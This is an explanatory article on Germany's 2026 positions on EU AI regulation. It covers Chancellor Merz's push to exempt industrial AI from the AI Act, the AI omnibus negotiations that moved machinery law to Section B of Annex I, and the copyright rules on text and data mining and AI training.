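# Germany's 2026 position on AI regulation: lighter AI Act duties for industry, stronger copyright protection

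## The two bodies of EU law and who speaks for Germany

Opening the Hanover industrial fair in April 2026, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to push for exempting industrial AI, where possible, from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In November 2026 Germany led fifteen EU states in asking the European Commission, the EU's executive, for new copyright law on AI. Germany also proposed that providers of generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, should pay for what their systems generate.

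These demands concern different kinds of law. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is close to a product safety law in that companies must meet standards before they sell, and public authorities check whether they do. Copyright gives authors, musicians and publishers private rights, and a rights holder who objects to the use of a work generally has to go to court. As an EU regulation, the AI Act binds companies directly. The EU's rules on copying works for automated analysis are in a directive, which each member state has to write into national law, so a German publisher relies on the German Copyright Act.

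### When the AI Act treats a system as high-risk

The European Commission divides AI systems under the Act into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The heavy obligations apply to the second level, high-risk systems. The third level includes chatbots and image generators. People should know that they are dealing with a machine, and providers must make generated content identifiable. The Act has no rules for the lowest level, which includes spam filters, video games and the great majority of AI systems in use.

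An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, which include CV sorting, credit scoring, exam marking and the examination of visa applications. Article 6(1) sets the test for products. "Industrial AI" is a political phrase, not a category in the Act, and a single factory could have systems that are high-risk on either ground and others that are not high-risk. Software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour would fall under Annex III. A camera that stops a robot arm when someone steps too close might be high-risk as part of a product, while a program that predicts when a bearing will wear out would probably face no high-risk duties.

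Under Article 6(1), a system must meet two conditions, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the product laws in Annex I. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before it goes on sale. A safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The camera on the robot arm fits that definition, but software that only tunes the robot for speed does not, unless a fault in it could hurt someone.

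The condition about independent checks is less strict than it sounds. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, the technical norms that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. Manufacturers keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This law (the AI omnibus) amended the AI Act in July 2026.

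Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that uses the system is a deployer and has lighter obligations. In outline:

- The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the exercise throughout the system's life.
- Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
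- Technical documentation must be ready before the system goes on sale, and the provider must keep it available to the authorities for ten years.
- The system must log events automatically, so that someone can later trace what it did.
- The provider must give deployers instructions that set out the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits.
- People must be able to supervise the system while it runs, override its output and stop it.
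- The system must be accurate enough for its purpose and withstand faults and attacks, including attempts to tamper with its training data.
- The provider must run a quality management system and take the product through a conformity assessment before attaching the CE mark.
- After the sale the provider must go on monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

None of these duties applies yet. The AI omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late.

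### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I has two sections, and a manufacturer's obligations depend heavily on which one lists its product law. Section A, in the current version of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, lists eleven laws on products such as toys, lifts, pressure equipment, radio equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. Manufacturers of these products must comply with both the product law and the AI Act's high-risk duties, though they may keep a single set of technical documentation and include the AI tests in procedures the product law already requires.

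Section B holds nine laws, on cars, tractors, motorcycles, marine equipment, railways, aviation and, since July 2026, machines. Article 6(1) still decides whether a system in one of these products is high-risk, but the duties apply only through the product law. When the Commission writes detailed rules under the aviation regulation, for example, it has to take the AI Act's requirements into account. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes Section B as laws that need further legislative work before they contain high-risk AI rules. Until the Commission has done that work, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not bind the manufacturer. How much lighter the eventual burden is depends on what the Commission writes.

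### Copyright, the opt-out and the collecting societies

Developers train generative models on very large collections of text, images or music, and they copy those works in the process. Robert Staats treats this copying as beyond doubt in *Gesetzliche Regelungsansätze bei KI-Nutzungen urheberrechtlich geschützter Werke* (2026), an essay on possible legislation. Staats is an executive board member of VG Wort, which manages authors' rights in texts, but he wrote in a personal capacity. Copying a work requires the rights holder's permission unless a legal exception applies.

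*Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) contains two such exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot forbid it. Article 4 lets anyone copy works to which they have lawful access and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, Article 4 permits mining for any purpose, including commercial ones. The Dutch delegation had proposed a general exception of this kind late in the negotiations. The directive dates from April 2019, three and a half years before ChatGPT's release.

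Article 4 does not apply where the rights holder has expressly reserved the use of the work, which is called an opt-out. Germany implemented Article 4 in section 44b of its Copyright Act and the research exception in section 60d. Under section 44b, an opt-out for works available online is valid only if it is machine-readable, so that the software collecting the data can detect it.

Lawyers disagree about whether these exceptions cover the training of AI models. Staats cites scholars on both sides, and in January 2026 a case on the question, *Like Company v Google*, was pending at the EU's Court of Justice. Lawyers also disagree about what makes an opt-out machine-readable, a question the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg took up in December 2025. If the exception does cover training, a developer may copy a work for free unless the rights holder has opted out, in which case the developer needs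 a licence. Staats expects nearly all rights holders to opt out, since they gain nothing by leaving works open, and concludes that the exception will have little practical use for most protected works. That is plausible for record companies and large publishers, but less so for a freelance photographer who has never heard of machine-readable reservations. VG Wort's interest in licensing is another reason for caution about the prediction.

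Licensing on this scale is hard to do one author at a time, so collecting societies license the works of many rights holders together, collect the money and distribute it among them. In Germany, GEMA does this for music and VG Wort for texts. The societies set tariffs or negotiate general agreements with associations of users. According to Staats, GEMA has declared an opt-out for its whole repertoire and offers AI licences, while VG Wort's general licence for companies permits some AI uses inside the firm. Direct deals between individual rights holders and AI providers were still rare, as far as he knew.

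For some uses, German law gives authors a claim to payment that only a collecting society can enforce. Under section 54 of the Copyright Act, for example, makers of copying devices and storage media pay a levy because people use these products to copy protected works. Authors do not have to prove that anyone copied a particular song or book.

### The copyright duties in the AI Act

The AI Act addresses copyright in Article 53, which applies to providers of general-purpose models. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build products on them. Point (c) of the first paragraph, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, to identify and respect opt-outs. Point (d) requires it to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. Under the Commission's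 template, this summary should list the main sources of the data, including large datasets and the most important internet domains.

Both duties have applied since August 2025. Providers of open-source models must also meet them, although the Act exempts most of these providers from other paperwork. *Recital 106* extends the copyright policy duty to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so that a company cannot gain an advantage by copying works in a country with laxer rules. But a recital only explains a law, and courts may give it less weight than an article.

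The duties are modest in practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, checks whether a provider has a policy and a summary. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108* makes explicit that the office does not examine the training data work by work. A songwriter usually cannot tell from a list of datasets and domains whether a particular song was used in training, and Article 53 gives the songwriter no right to payment. Staats wants lawmakers to review the summary requirement. He argues that providers can be more exact, citing the copyright settlement of the American AI company Anthropic, which came with a searchable database of individual works.

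### How the EU makes a law, and why Germany has to ask

Under Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union, only the Commission can propose EU laws, with few exceptions. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the twenty-seven governments, each work out a position on the Commission's draft. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in a trilogue to settle a common text, which both institutions must adopt. In the Council, most laws need a qualified majority, which means at least fifteen states that together have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany has nearly a fifth of the population but cannot pass or block a law alone.

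The AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to adoption. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Council settled its position in December 2022. Parliament followed in June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The AI omnibus went much faster. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it was in force on 27 July 2026. White & Case attributes the speed to the deadline of 2 August, when most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun to apply.

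A government that wants a new law therefore has to persuade the Commission to draft one. Several governments can write to it together, or the Council can make a formal request by simple majority under Article 241 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. The Commission may decline, but it must give reasons for refusing a formal request. Such appeals can influence the Commission. In October 2020, the heads of government asked it for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems, and six months later it proposed the AI Act.

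A law can empower the Commission to add rules later without most of this procedure. These rules, called delegated acts, are binding and supplement the law or change its less essential parts. Under the AI Act, a delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three, but neither can rewrite the text. The AI omnibus requires the Commission to use this method to specify, by 2 August 2027, where the product laws in Section A already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that manufacturers can drop the duplicate duty.

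### The German offices

Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right Christian Democratic Union (CDU), has led a coalition with the CDU's Bavarian sister party, the CSU, and the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD) since May 2025. As chancellor, he sets the broad lines of German policy and represents Germany in the European Council, where the heads of state and government give the EU political direction but pass no laws. His promise in Hanover, which heise online's *Chancellor Merz* reported, was therefore a promise to argue for a change he could not make alone.

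Stefanie Hubig (SPD) is federal minister of justice and consumer protection, and her ministry is responsible for copyright. Wolfram Weimer, a former publisher with no party membership, is the federal government's commissioner for culture and the media, an office within the Chancellery. He represents the interests of film, music, publishing and the press within the government but is not in charge of copyright legislation.

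Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger is responsible for the AI Act. Previously the head of a retail group, he took over the newly created digital ministry for the CDU in May 2025. The ministry's tasks include the German law that names the Federal Network Agency as a supervisory authority for AI. That law was still in preparation when Merz spoke in Hanover.

Different parties therefore lead the ministries responsible for the AI Act and copyright. German ministries have to agree on a common position before a vote in the Council. When they cannot, Germany usually abstains, and under the qualified majority rule an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

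## Merz's demand to free industrial AI, April to July 2026

On the evening of Sunday, 19 April 2026, Merz told an audience that had been asking for such a promise that he would work to ease European AI regulation and, "wenn möglich", release industrial AI from a regulatory corset that he found too tight. Edinger (2026), in *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*, quoted the German sentence in the left-wing daily junge Welt. heise online translated "wenn möglich" as "if possible", while Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* has "where possible". "Where possible" suggests a plan to exempt some kinds of industrial AI and leave others under the Act. "If possible" is closer to the German and leaves open whether any would be exempted. On either reading, Merz could later accept less than a full exemption without breaking his promise.

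Merz argued that the Act's drafters could not have known how widely companies would use AI. He also expected AI to make factories more productive, save resources and above all cut costs, which would help German industry compete. His first argument applies better to chatbots than to factory AI. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the Commission proposed the Act, but manufacturers were already using machine vision and predictive maintenance when the Commission drafted it.

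The economic argument depends on how much the Act would slow companies down, which nobody could measure in April 2026 because the high-risk duties did not yet apply. In a survey by the network equipment maker Cisco, cited by Edinger, 65 percent of German industrial firms used AI in production, compared with 61 percent in the EU and 56 percent worldwide. So the prospect of the Act had not kept German firms from adopting AI, though the survey cannot show what they would do once the duties apply.

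The Chancellery published a German transcript and a short English summary, *Hannover Messe creates solutions for the challenges of the future* (German Federal Government, 2026). The summary covers the economic argument but omits the promise of an exemption.

### What Germany had asked for before April

Berlin had been pressing for changes since October 2025, when it sent Brussels a ten-page wish list for the planned revision of EU digital law. Heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reported that some of the requests went far beyond the usual minor amendments. On the AI Act, MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* reported that the ministry wanted a one-year delay and lighter obligations for small and medium-sized companies. The ministry also wanted to abolish the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public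 bodies and some private deployers must carry out before they use certain high-risk systems.

Early on, after an EU summit, Merz spoke of a fairly extensive list of proposals from industry, including start-ups, and said he expected a new omnibus law to take up many of them, according to osna.fm's *German Chancellor Merz Calls for Full Overhaul of EU AI Rules*. France supported him at this stage. Armangau and Genovese (2025), in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*, reported on 18 November that both governments backed the Commission's plan to ease its AI and data rules. Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, met that day at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin.

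Germany's comments in the following February were technical. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the remarks of twenty-one governments on a draft of the omnibus. Germany asked for a fixed delay of twelve months for all high-risk systems. It disliked the Commission's idea of tying the start date to the readiness of standards, since companies cannot prepare for a date they do not know. It was also sceptical about the Commission's proposal to stop requiring providers to register a short explanation when they decide that their system is not high-risk.

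Also in February, ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* called the request surprising because the Act already explained how it relates to product law.

Two days after the Hanover speech, the government set out its position in a reply to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. Bundesregierung (2026), signed by a state secretary in the digital ministry, lists what Germany had been seeking in the negotiations. Germany wanted to avoid double regulation of industries that already have strict rules, without lowering the Act's level of protection. It also wanted conformity assessments to follow the procedures of the product laws, partly to prevent queues at the independent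 bodies that carry out the assessments. The government did not ask in the reply for whole sectors to be taken out of the Act, so Merz had gone further in Hanover.

Wildberger's position was somewhere between the two. In a speech at the fair on 20 April, he complained that the Council's draft did not go far enough (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*). He said high-risk AI should not face duplicate requirements, especially in industries with their own rules.

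### Industry's complaint about double regulation

The German electrical and digital industry association, ZVEI, had complained about double regulation for some time. Its president, Gunther Kegel, said in Hanover that industrial AI needed no further laws for now. Hartmut Rauen, deputy executive director of the mechanical engineering association VDMA, said in PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* that the Act was causing uncertainty and delaying the spread of AI in the machinery industry. He called the omnibus the last chance to spare machine makers a double burden. The Federation of German Industries, BDI, was warier of the omnibus. It warned in a 2026 entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Weiterentwicklung des Rechtsrahmens im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz (AI Act)*, that the Commission's draft could add complexity unless lawmakers made targeted changes.

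At the fair, however, the presidents of BDI and VDMA talked mainly about Germany's high costs and the need for structural reforms. For much of German industry, the AI Act was one of several complaints, and probably not the biggest.

Siemens made the most specific threat. Its chief executive, Roland Busch, told Bloomberg that unless the Act changed, the group would direct most of a planned €1 billion of AI investment to the United States and China, according to Edinger. The threat is hard to judge from outside. The AI Act applies to products sold in the EU, so Siemens could not avoid the duties on its European sales by developing products elsewhere. It could, though, launch new products outside Europe first and delay or skip their European release.

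On 9 April, DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels association of the digital technology industry, set out the full legal argument in a *Q&A* (2026) that answers ten criticisms of the plan to move every product law from Section A of Annex I to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE first complains that a robot maker has to assess risks, write technical documentation and control quality under the Machinery Regulation, and then do much of this again under the AI Act. The two laws also define "safety component" slightly differently.

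Independent assessors were also in short supply. A body that certifies medical devices may check the AI requirements only after authorities have separately confirmed its competence to do so. Of 44 such bodies, only about 20 intended to apply. Many manufacturers that normally assess their own products would lose that option in practice, because the Act allows it only if they also follow harmonised standards for AI. Those standards were late, and DIGITALEUROPE expected them to cover only part of the Act. The manufacturers would then have to pay for an outside assessment, and there might be no body qualified to carry it out.

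Part of this is overstated. DIGITALEUROPE writes that the two assessments are legally distinct and that companies cannot merge them, but it later describes Article 43(3) of the Act, under which the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product law and the assessor examines the AI requirements as part of it. The Act therefore already provided for a combined procedure. This leaves the narrower complaint that the combined procedure checks some things twice and that too few bodies can carry it out. That is still a serious problem for a small manufacturer.

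All sides in Brussels agreed on a delay, which would help with the missing assessors and standards. DIGITALEUROPE argued that without a change to Annex I, manufacturers would be in the same position in 2027 or 2028. It is right about the duplicate requirements, because a delay would not remove them.

### The case for one common law

The opponents included consumer groups, doctors, trade unions, testing companies and several governments. The *Open joint letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) published with other organisations, argued that the Act exists to deal with AI-specific risks that the product laws do not explicitly address. TÜV AI.Lab, an offshoot of Germany's technical inspection companies, had found no AI-specific requirements in eleven of the twelve product laws then in Section A, according to DIGITALEUROPE.

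Denmark, Slovenia and Spain made the most detailed case in an informal paper, *Simplification Without Deregulation*. Spain had joined Germany in February in asking for clarity on machinery, but it did not want the machinery law to leave Section A. The paper compares what the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act require of a company's quality management. The AI Act covers the whole life of the training data, while the Machinery Regulation does not mention training data. Under the AI Act, a company must monitor its product after the sale and report serious incidents. The Machinery Regulation, in the three governments' reading, requires a register of complaints and immediate corrective action. Its quality rules also concern manufacturing, while those in the AI Act concern software development.

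The gap matters for a product such as the camera on the robot arm. Even if the camera and its wiring are flawless, the system could fail to recognise a crouching worker because its training images showed only people standing. An inspector checking how the factory builds the camera would not find that fault.

DIGITALEUROPE replied that TÜV AI.Lab's finding described the existing law, not the law after the move. It said the Commission would write AI requirements into each product law and all the high-risk obligations would remain, but the three governments said several of them would cease to apply.

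The two sides were partly talking about different duties. Some of the AI Act's high-risk duties concern the system, such as accuracy, and others concern the company, such as quality management. DIGITALEUROPE's list of what would remain contains system requirements, while the three governments' list of what would disappear consists mostly of company duties. The draft omnibus's wording for aviation supports the governments' view, since it mentions only the system requirements.

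How much a move would weaken protection therefore depends on what the product law already requires of companies. Medical device law requires quality management and monitoring after the sale, so the loss of protection there might be small. The three governments' comparison suggests a larger loss for machines.

Parliament's text would also have barred the Commission from exceeding the AI Act's requirements when it adapted the product laws. DIGITALEUROPE cited this as a safeguard against diverging laws, but the upper limit would not have required the Commission to demand as much as the Act does.

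The parties also disagreed about whether Section B suited these products. The three governments argued that in aviation and similar sectors, a public authority typically approves a product before it goes on the market. Under most Section A laws, the manufacturer is responsible for compliance and demonstrates it by following standards. DIGITALEUROPE answered that marine equipment had been in Section B from the start, although the law governing it follows the same pattern as those in Section A. It added that nobody accused the EU of regulating AI in cars or aircraft inconsistently. This second point is weaker because the Commission had not yet written most of the AI rules for those sectors.

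The TIC Council, which represents the testing industry, warned of a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE thought this estimate assumed a full legislative procedure for each product law, whereas Parliament wanted the Commission to use delegated acts, which are much faster. It claimed that any extra delay would be negligible. That claim is hard to reconcile with its own account of the standards. If the EU's standards bodies were struggling to finish one set of AI standards for all sectors, a dozen committees adapting them to separate products would also need time. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain pointed out that lawmakers were postponing the Act because the common standards were late, and that switching to sector rules would mean starting new standards from scratch.

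Each camp had money at stake, though the doctors and consumer groups did not. DIGITALEUROPE accused the testing companies of defending a steady supply of compulsory assessments, which is a fair point about the TÜV companies and the TIC Council, but its own members would save the fees for those assessments. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, told Bracy that unnecessary compliance costs were as high as €31 billion (*EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*).

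The two sides may also disagree over one law or many because they have different companies in mind. A firm that makes only lifts would prefer to find everything in the lift law, while a firm that sells the same vision software to makers of lifts, toys and robots is better off meeting a single standard once. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain wanted to keep that standard. To reduce duplication, they proposed a single application and assessment under both laws, joint guidelines, targeted amendments where someone had identified a duplicate duty, and "bridge standards" to show when a product law needs supplementing.

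### From the Commission's proposal to the failed talks

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 mainly changed when the high-risk duties would start. They would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available, or twelve months after for AI in products. The proposal included the start dates that later became law, but only as the latest possible dates. It did not move the product laws out of Section A.

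Parliament's centre-right wanted much more. Digital Watch reported that by February the European People's Party (EPP), which includes the CDU and CSU, was calling for a lighter regime for all industrial sectors. The liberal Renew group favoured broad exemptions for industrial AI and for AI that businesses sell to one another. The European Conservatives and Reformers, further to the right, wanted relief for systems that have no safety function. Together, these groups came close to a majority. On 26 March Parliament adopted its negotiating position, which would move all twelve laws to Section B.

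Parliament's plan was a poor match for Merz's phrase, which Reuters understood as a call for more freedom for industry than for consumer uses. Section A covered toys and smartwatches as well as robots, and the plan would have moved them all. It would have left software that assigns tasks to factory workers, an Annex III use, under the high-risk duties.

Most governments in the Council opposed the plan, which left Merz in the minority there, although a majority of Parliament was on his side. On 17 April, two days before his Hanover speech, the Council's secretariat sent the member states' ambassadors a new negotiating position, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (Council of the EU, 2026). Several countries strongly opposed merging the two sections, according to a working document cited in Agence Europe's *EU27 define their ‘red lines’ for negotiations with European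 Parliament*. MLex's *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* also found governments largely opposed. On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI and were knowingly heading for a conflict with Parliament.

The negotiators met on 28 April and gave up early the next morning after about twelve hours. Citing people with direct knowledge of the talks, Foo (2026) reported in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* that the cause was the exemption of sectors with their own product rules. The two sides had already agreed to delay the high-risk duties, but the delay was part of the same law, as was a new ban on "nudifier" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. Without a new law by 2 August, the high-risk duties would have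 started on the original date.

That deadline gave Parliament's centre-right some leverage, and opponents resented the group for using it. heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a negotiator for the Greens, accused Merz of holding the legislative process hostage and the CDU and CSU of blocking the nudifier ban. His Dutch colleague Kim van Sparrentak spoke of a "coup" by the German wing of the EPP. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had negotiated the original AI Act for Parliament, warned that a complete shift would produce "twelve separate compliance logics", but he was willing to look for alternatives with the Council. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, blamed the governments and said the Council had to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy.

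During the talks, VDMA advised lawmakers to keep the original rules if they could not agree on a substantial simplification. It supported moving the Machinery Regulation to Section B, but thought the negotiators had attached so many complicated conditions to the move that a partial solution might do more harm than good.

### The coalition dispute

SPD lawmakers in Merz's coalition wrote to the German members of the European Parliament, urging them to oppose changes that would weaken the Act's framework, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*, which relies on a Euractiv report. They argued that sectoral exemptions could create inconsistencies and gaps and reduce protection, above all for consumers. Their concern for consumers was reasonable because Parliament's plan included toys and smartwatches, even though Merz spoke only of industry.

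The trade unions, traditionally close to the SPD, were more worried about workers. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) wrote to the federal labour minister on 23 March, warning that people who work alongside machines would lose the Act's protection. After the failed talks, the European federation industriAll Europe wrote to the Commission that removing sectors would weaken safeguards for workers and undermine the EU's common approach to AI.

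Such a split would often lead Germany to abstain in the Council. According to Laura Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), Merz instead disregarded the SPD and lobbied other governments and the Commission himself. Caroli knows the negotiations well but is not a neutral observer. She advised Benifei on the original Act and publicly criticised the delay in April. She also suggests that the EPP followed Berlin's lead at the failed talks, but presents this only as an allegation. Her account of Merz's lobbying is easier to believe because it fits his public promise and what happened next.

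### The deal of 7 May and its adoption

In the week after the breakdown, advocates of industry's position won the backing of France and Italy, Caroli reports, and the Council softened its mandate. The Commission, which had firmly opposed the exemptions, had already begun to give way. French and Italian support mattered because Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population and, with one more state, could have blocked any text in the Council.

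Negotiators reached an agreement at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May, after nine hours of talks. Only one of the twelve product laws, the Machinery Regulation, would move to Section B, and the Commission would have to add AI requirements for machines by 2 August 2028. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* called the transfer a key German demand and one of the main sticking points. Kokalari said Parliament had wanted to move all twelve laws and the Council had accepted one. She denied that this was a concession to Germany alone, since many European companies had complained about the rules for machines.

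Her denial has some basis. The ten governments that wrote to Brussels in February, including France and Italy, had asked about machinery in particular. In May they only had to move from asking for clarity about machines to supporting a transfer, without adopting Merz's call to free industrial AI in general. The result is closer to the February letter than to the Hanover speech.

The choice of machines is harder to explain by the arguments about overlap. Medical device law already included more of the AI Act's duties for companies than the Machinery Regulation did, so by that reasoning the case for medical devices was stronger. But machines had more powerful advocates and did not raise the same fears for patients.

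The deal also met the SPD's objection better than the unions'. Toys, smartwatches and medical devices stayed in Section A, so the Act still directly protects the consumers and patients who use them. Workers are the people most likely to stand next to a high-risk machine, and their protection now depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

Industry welcomed the result, with reservations. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) called it a major win for manufacturers and estimated that a typical small or medium-sized machine maker would save up to €600,000 in the first year. That estimate comes from an association that had campaigned for the change. In *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), the German digital association Bitkom welcomed the end of duplicate checks but thought the compromise fell short of what was possible.

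Merz presented the outcome as his government's success. At a ZVEI conference in Berlin on 20 May, he said that the government had pushed for machines to be largely exempt from the AI Act, and that Germany could now make full use of AI in that industry (Merz, 2026, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*). A month earlier in Hanover, he had promised to seek freedom for industrial AI, but in Berlin he spoke only of machines. Radio equipment, an obvious concern for ZVEI's electrical and digital companies, was still in Section A.

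Germany got at least as long a delay as it had asked for. The duties for AI in products were postponed by twelve months, as it had proposed in February, and those for the sensitive uses in Annex III by sixteen months, both to fixed dates.

Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Few members would vote against a law that contained both the delay and the nudifier ban, but more than a quarter of those taking part abstained. The Council also adopted the text, and the EU published it on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

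### German demands beyond machines

Medical devices are the most obvious unresolved case. DIGITALEUROPE complained on the day of the deal that companies in this sector, 95 percent of them small or medium-sized, still faced overlapping obligations. It pointed to a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 meant to fix this. Wildberger's objection to duplicate requirements in regulated industries applies to medical devices as much as to machines.

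Caroli expects the next large dispute to be about personal data. The Commission has proposed another omnibus law that would, among other things, recognise AI training as a legitimate interest for processing personal data. This proposal has no deadline comparable to 2 August. Caroli expects Germany to use the momentum of the AI omnibus to help its struggling companies. Merz told the ZVEI conference that Germans should talk more about data security and less about data protection.

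The government also has two standing demands that do not require a new law. It wants to remove certain uses from the list in Annex III through procedures in the AI Act. In the AI Board, where the member states advise the Commission, it also regularly asks for new guidelines on what counts as an AI system. It wants the guidelines to make clear that simple statistical models, such as linear regression, fall outside the Act. A program that uses such a model to predict bearing wear would then not legally be an AI system, whatever machine it was part of.

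## What the amended AI Act changes for AI in machines

Merz said in May that machines would be largely exempt from the AI Act, and most of the Act will indeed not apply directly to the AI that keeps a machine from hurting someone. But the law that created the exemption, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also obliges the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission appears not to have published a draft by early December 2026, so it is still unclear how much manufacturers will gain from the exemption.

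### From Section A to Section B

The AI omnibus moves machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. It deletes the Machinery Directive of 2006, the first item in Section A, and adds the Machinery Regulation of 2023 to the end of Section B. The Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027.

Recital 42 justifies the move on the grounds that applying the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act together "might lead to overlaps". But according to recital 37, the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", so the two recitals seem to reflect opposing sides of the dispute about double regulation.

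Article 2(2) settles what is left of the AI Act for high-risk AI in a Section B product:

- Article 6(1), the test of whether AI in a product is high-risk, still applies.
- Article 60a, which is new, lets member states allow companies to test such AI in real-world conditions, following a plan agreed with the authorities.
- Articles 102 to 112 mostly amend other EU laws. They also contain the rules on systems already on the market and on the Commission's reviews of the Act.
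- Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments known as regulatory sandboxes, apply only once the product law includes the high-risk requirements.

The AI Act no longer sets a machine maker's duties as a provider or the penalties for breaching them. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaches of its high-risk duties, whereas member states set the penalties for breaches of machinery law.

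The amendment also removes the Article 26 duties for the factory that buys the machine, because that article is not among those that still apply. As a deployer, the factory would have had to assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it.

The exemption does not cover the uses listed in Annex III, so software that assigns tasks to workers stays under the AI Act even if the supplier delivers it with a machine.

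### What the Commission has to write

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets out the essential health and safety requirements for machines. It is separate from the AI Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery annex by delegated act, under new paragraphs in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation.

The additions must reflect the AI Act's "relevant requirements" for the system itself, such as accuracy, logging and human oversight. They must also reflect the company's duties under Article 17 (quality management), Article 19 (keeping logs), Article 72 (monitoring after the sale) and Article 73 (reporting serious incidents). The resulting level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act.

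This largely answers the concern of Denmark, Slovenia and Spain, which had warned that a move to Section B would remove the company duties in particular. The aviation provisions, by contrast, still mention only the system requirements. The machine provisions lack the ceiling that Parliament had wanted, so the Commission could in principle require more of a machine maker than the AI Act does.

It could also require less, because the word "relevant" lets it decide which requirements matter for machines. Testing data for bias is important for a camera that has to recognise workers of every height and skin colour, but much less so for software that monitors hydraulic pressure. The company duties may also be hard to fit in. Annex III deals with how a machine must be designed and built, so a requirement that a robot log its movements would fit more easily than a company's duty to report accidents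 to the authorities.

The Commission's list does not include the duties of deployers. This is the clearest loss of protection in the machinery deal, because the omnibus removes these duties without requiring a replacement. German works councils have a separate right to be informed about planned uses of AI, but many smaller firms have no works council.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the trade unions' view in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). They describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system does not react, and afterwards no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. If the Commission carries out its instructions properly, such a record should exist, because the list of requirements includes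 logging and incident reporting. They also complain that nobody yet knows how each requirement will be carried over, which is harder to answer.

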